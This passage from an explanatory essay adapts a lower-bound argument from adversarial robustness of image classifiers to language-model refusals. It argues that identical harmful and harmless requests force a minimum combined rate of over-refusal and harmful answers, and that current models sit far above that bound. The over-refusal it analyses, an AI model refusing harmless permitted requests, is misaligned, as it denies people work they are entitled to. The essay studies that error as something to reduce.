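Bhagoji and colleagues did this for image classifiers. They paired images from different classes that were so close that an attacker could turn both into the same picture, making as many pairs as possible and using each image only once. No classifier can get both images in a pair right under attack, so 200 pairs among 2,000 images from each of two classes would force an error rate of at least 200/4,000, or 5 per cent.

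They applied the method to two classes from each of three datasets and compared the results with networks trained to be robust. The networks made more errors than the bound required, and the gap grew with attack strength, especially on CIFAR-10. Bounds of this kind are zero at the attack sizes researchers usually test, as Yang and colleagues note, so the known limit explains none of the errors that networks make at those sizes. The true limit may be somewhat higher, because a larger sample would contain more close pairs. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends this work to problems with many classes and other measures of error.

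The same calculation works for refusals. Suppose a test contains 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, and 20 of the harmful ones are identical to 20 of the harmless ones, because a poisoner and a novelist can ask the same question. A model that receives only the text and must either answer or refuse will get one request in each pair wrong. Its over-refusal rate and its rate of harmful answers must therefore total at least 2 per cent.

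No training recipe can remove that limit under these assumptions. But if the best existing models had rates of 10 per cent each, or 20 per cent in total, they could cut their errors by nine-tenths before reaching it. A comparison of those models might show a steep tradeoff unrelated to the 20 identical pairs. Developers could also avoid the limit by changing the assumptions, for example by giving the model reliable information about the user or training it to give a partial answer that is safe for both people.

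The achievable frontier lies between what existing models achieve and what a proof rules out. For image classifiers, that gap is still large, so it is unclear how much of the remaining loss is avoidable. For refusals and for resistance to pressure, researchers have mostly measured only what existing models can do. Hussain and Nielbo's argument that a model needs new information to be more selective is informal, and it does not establish how much resistance and receptivity a model could have without that information.
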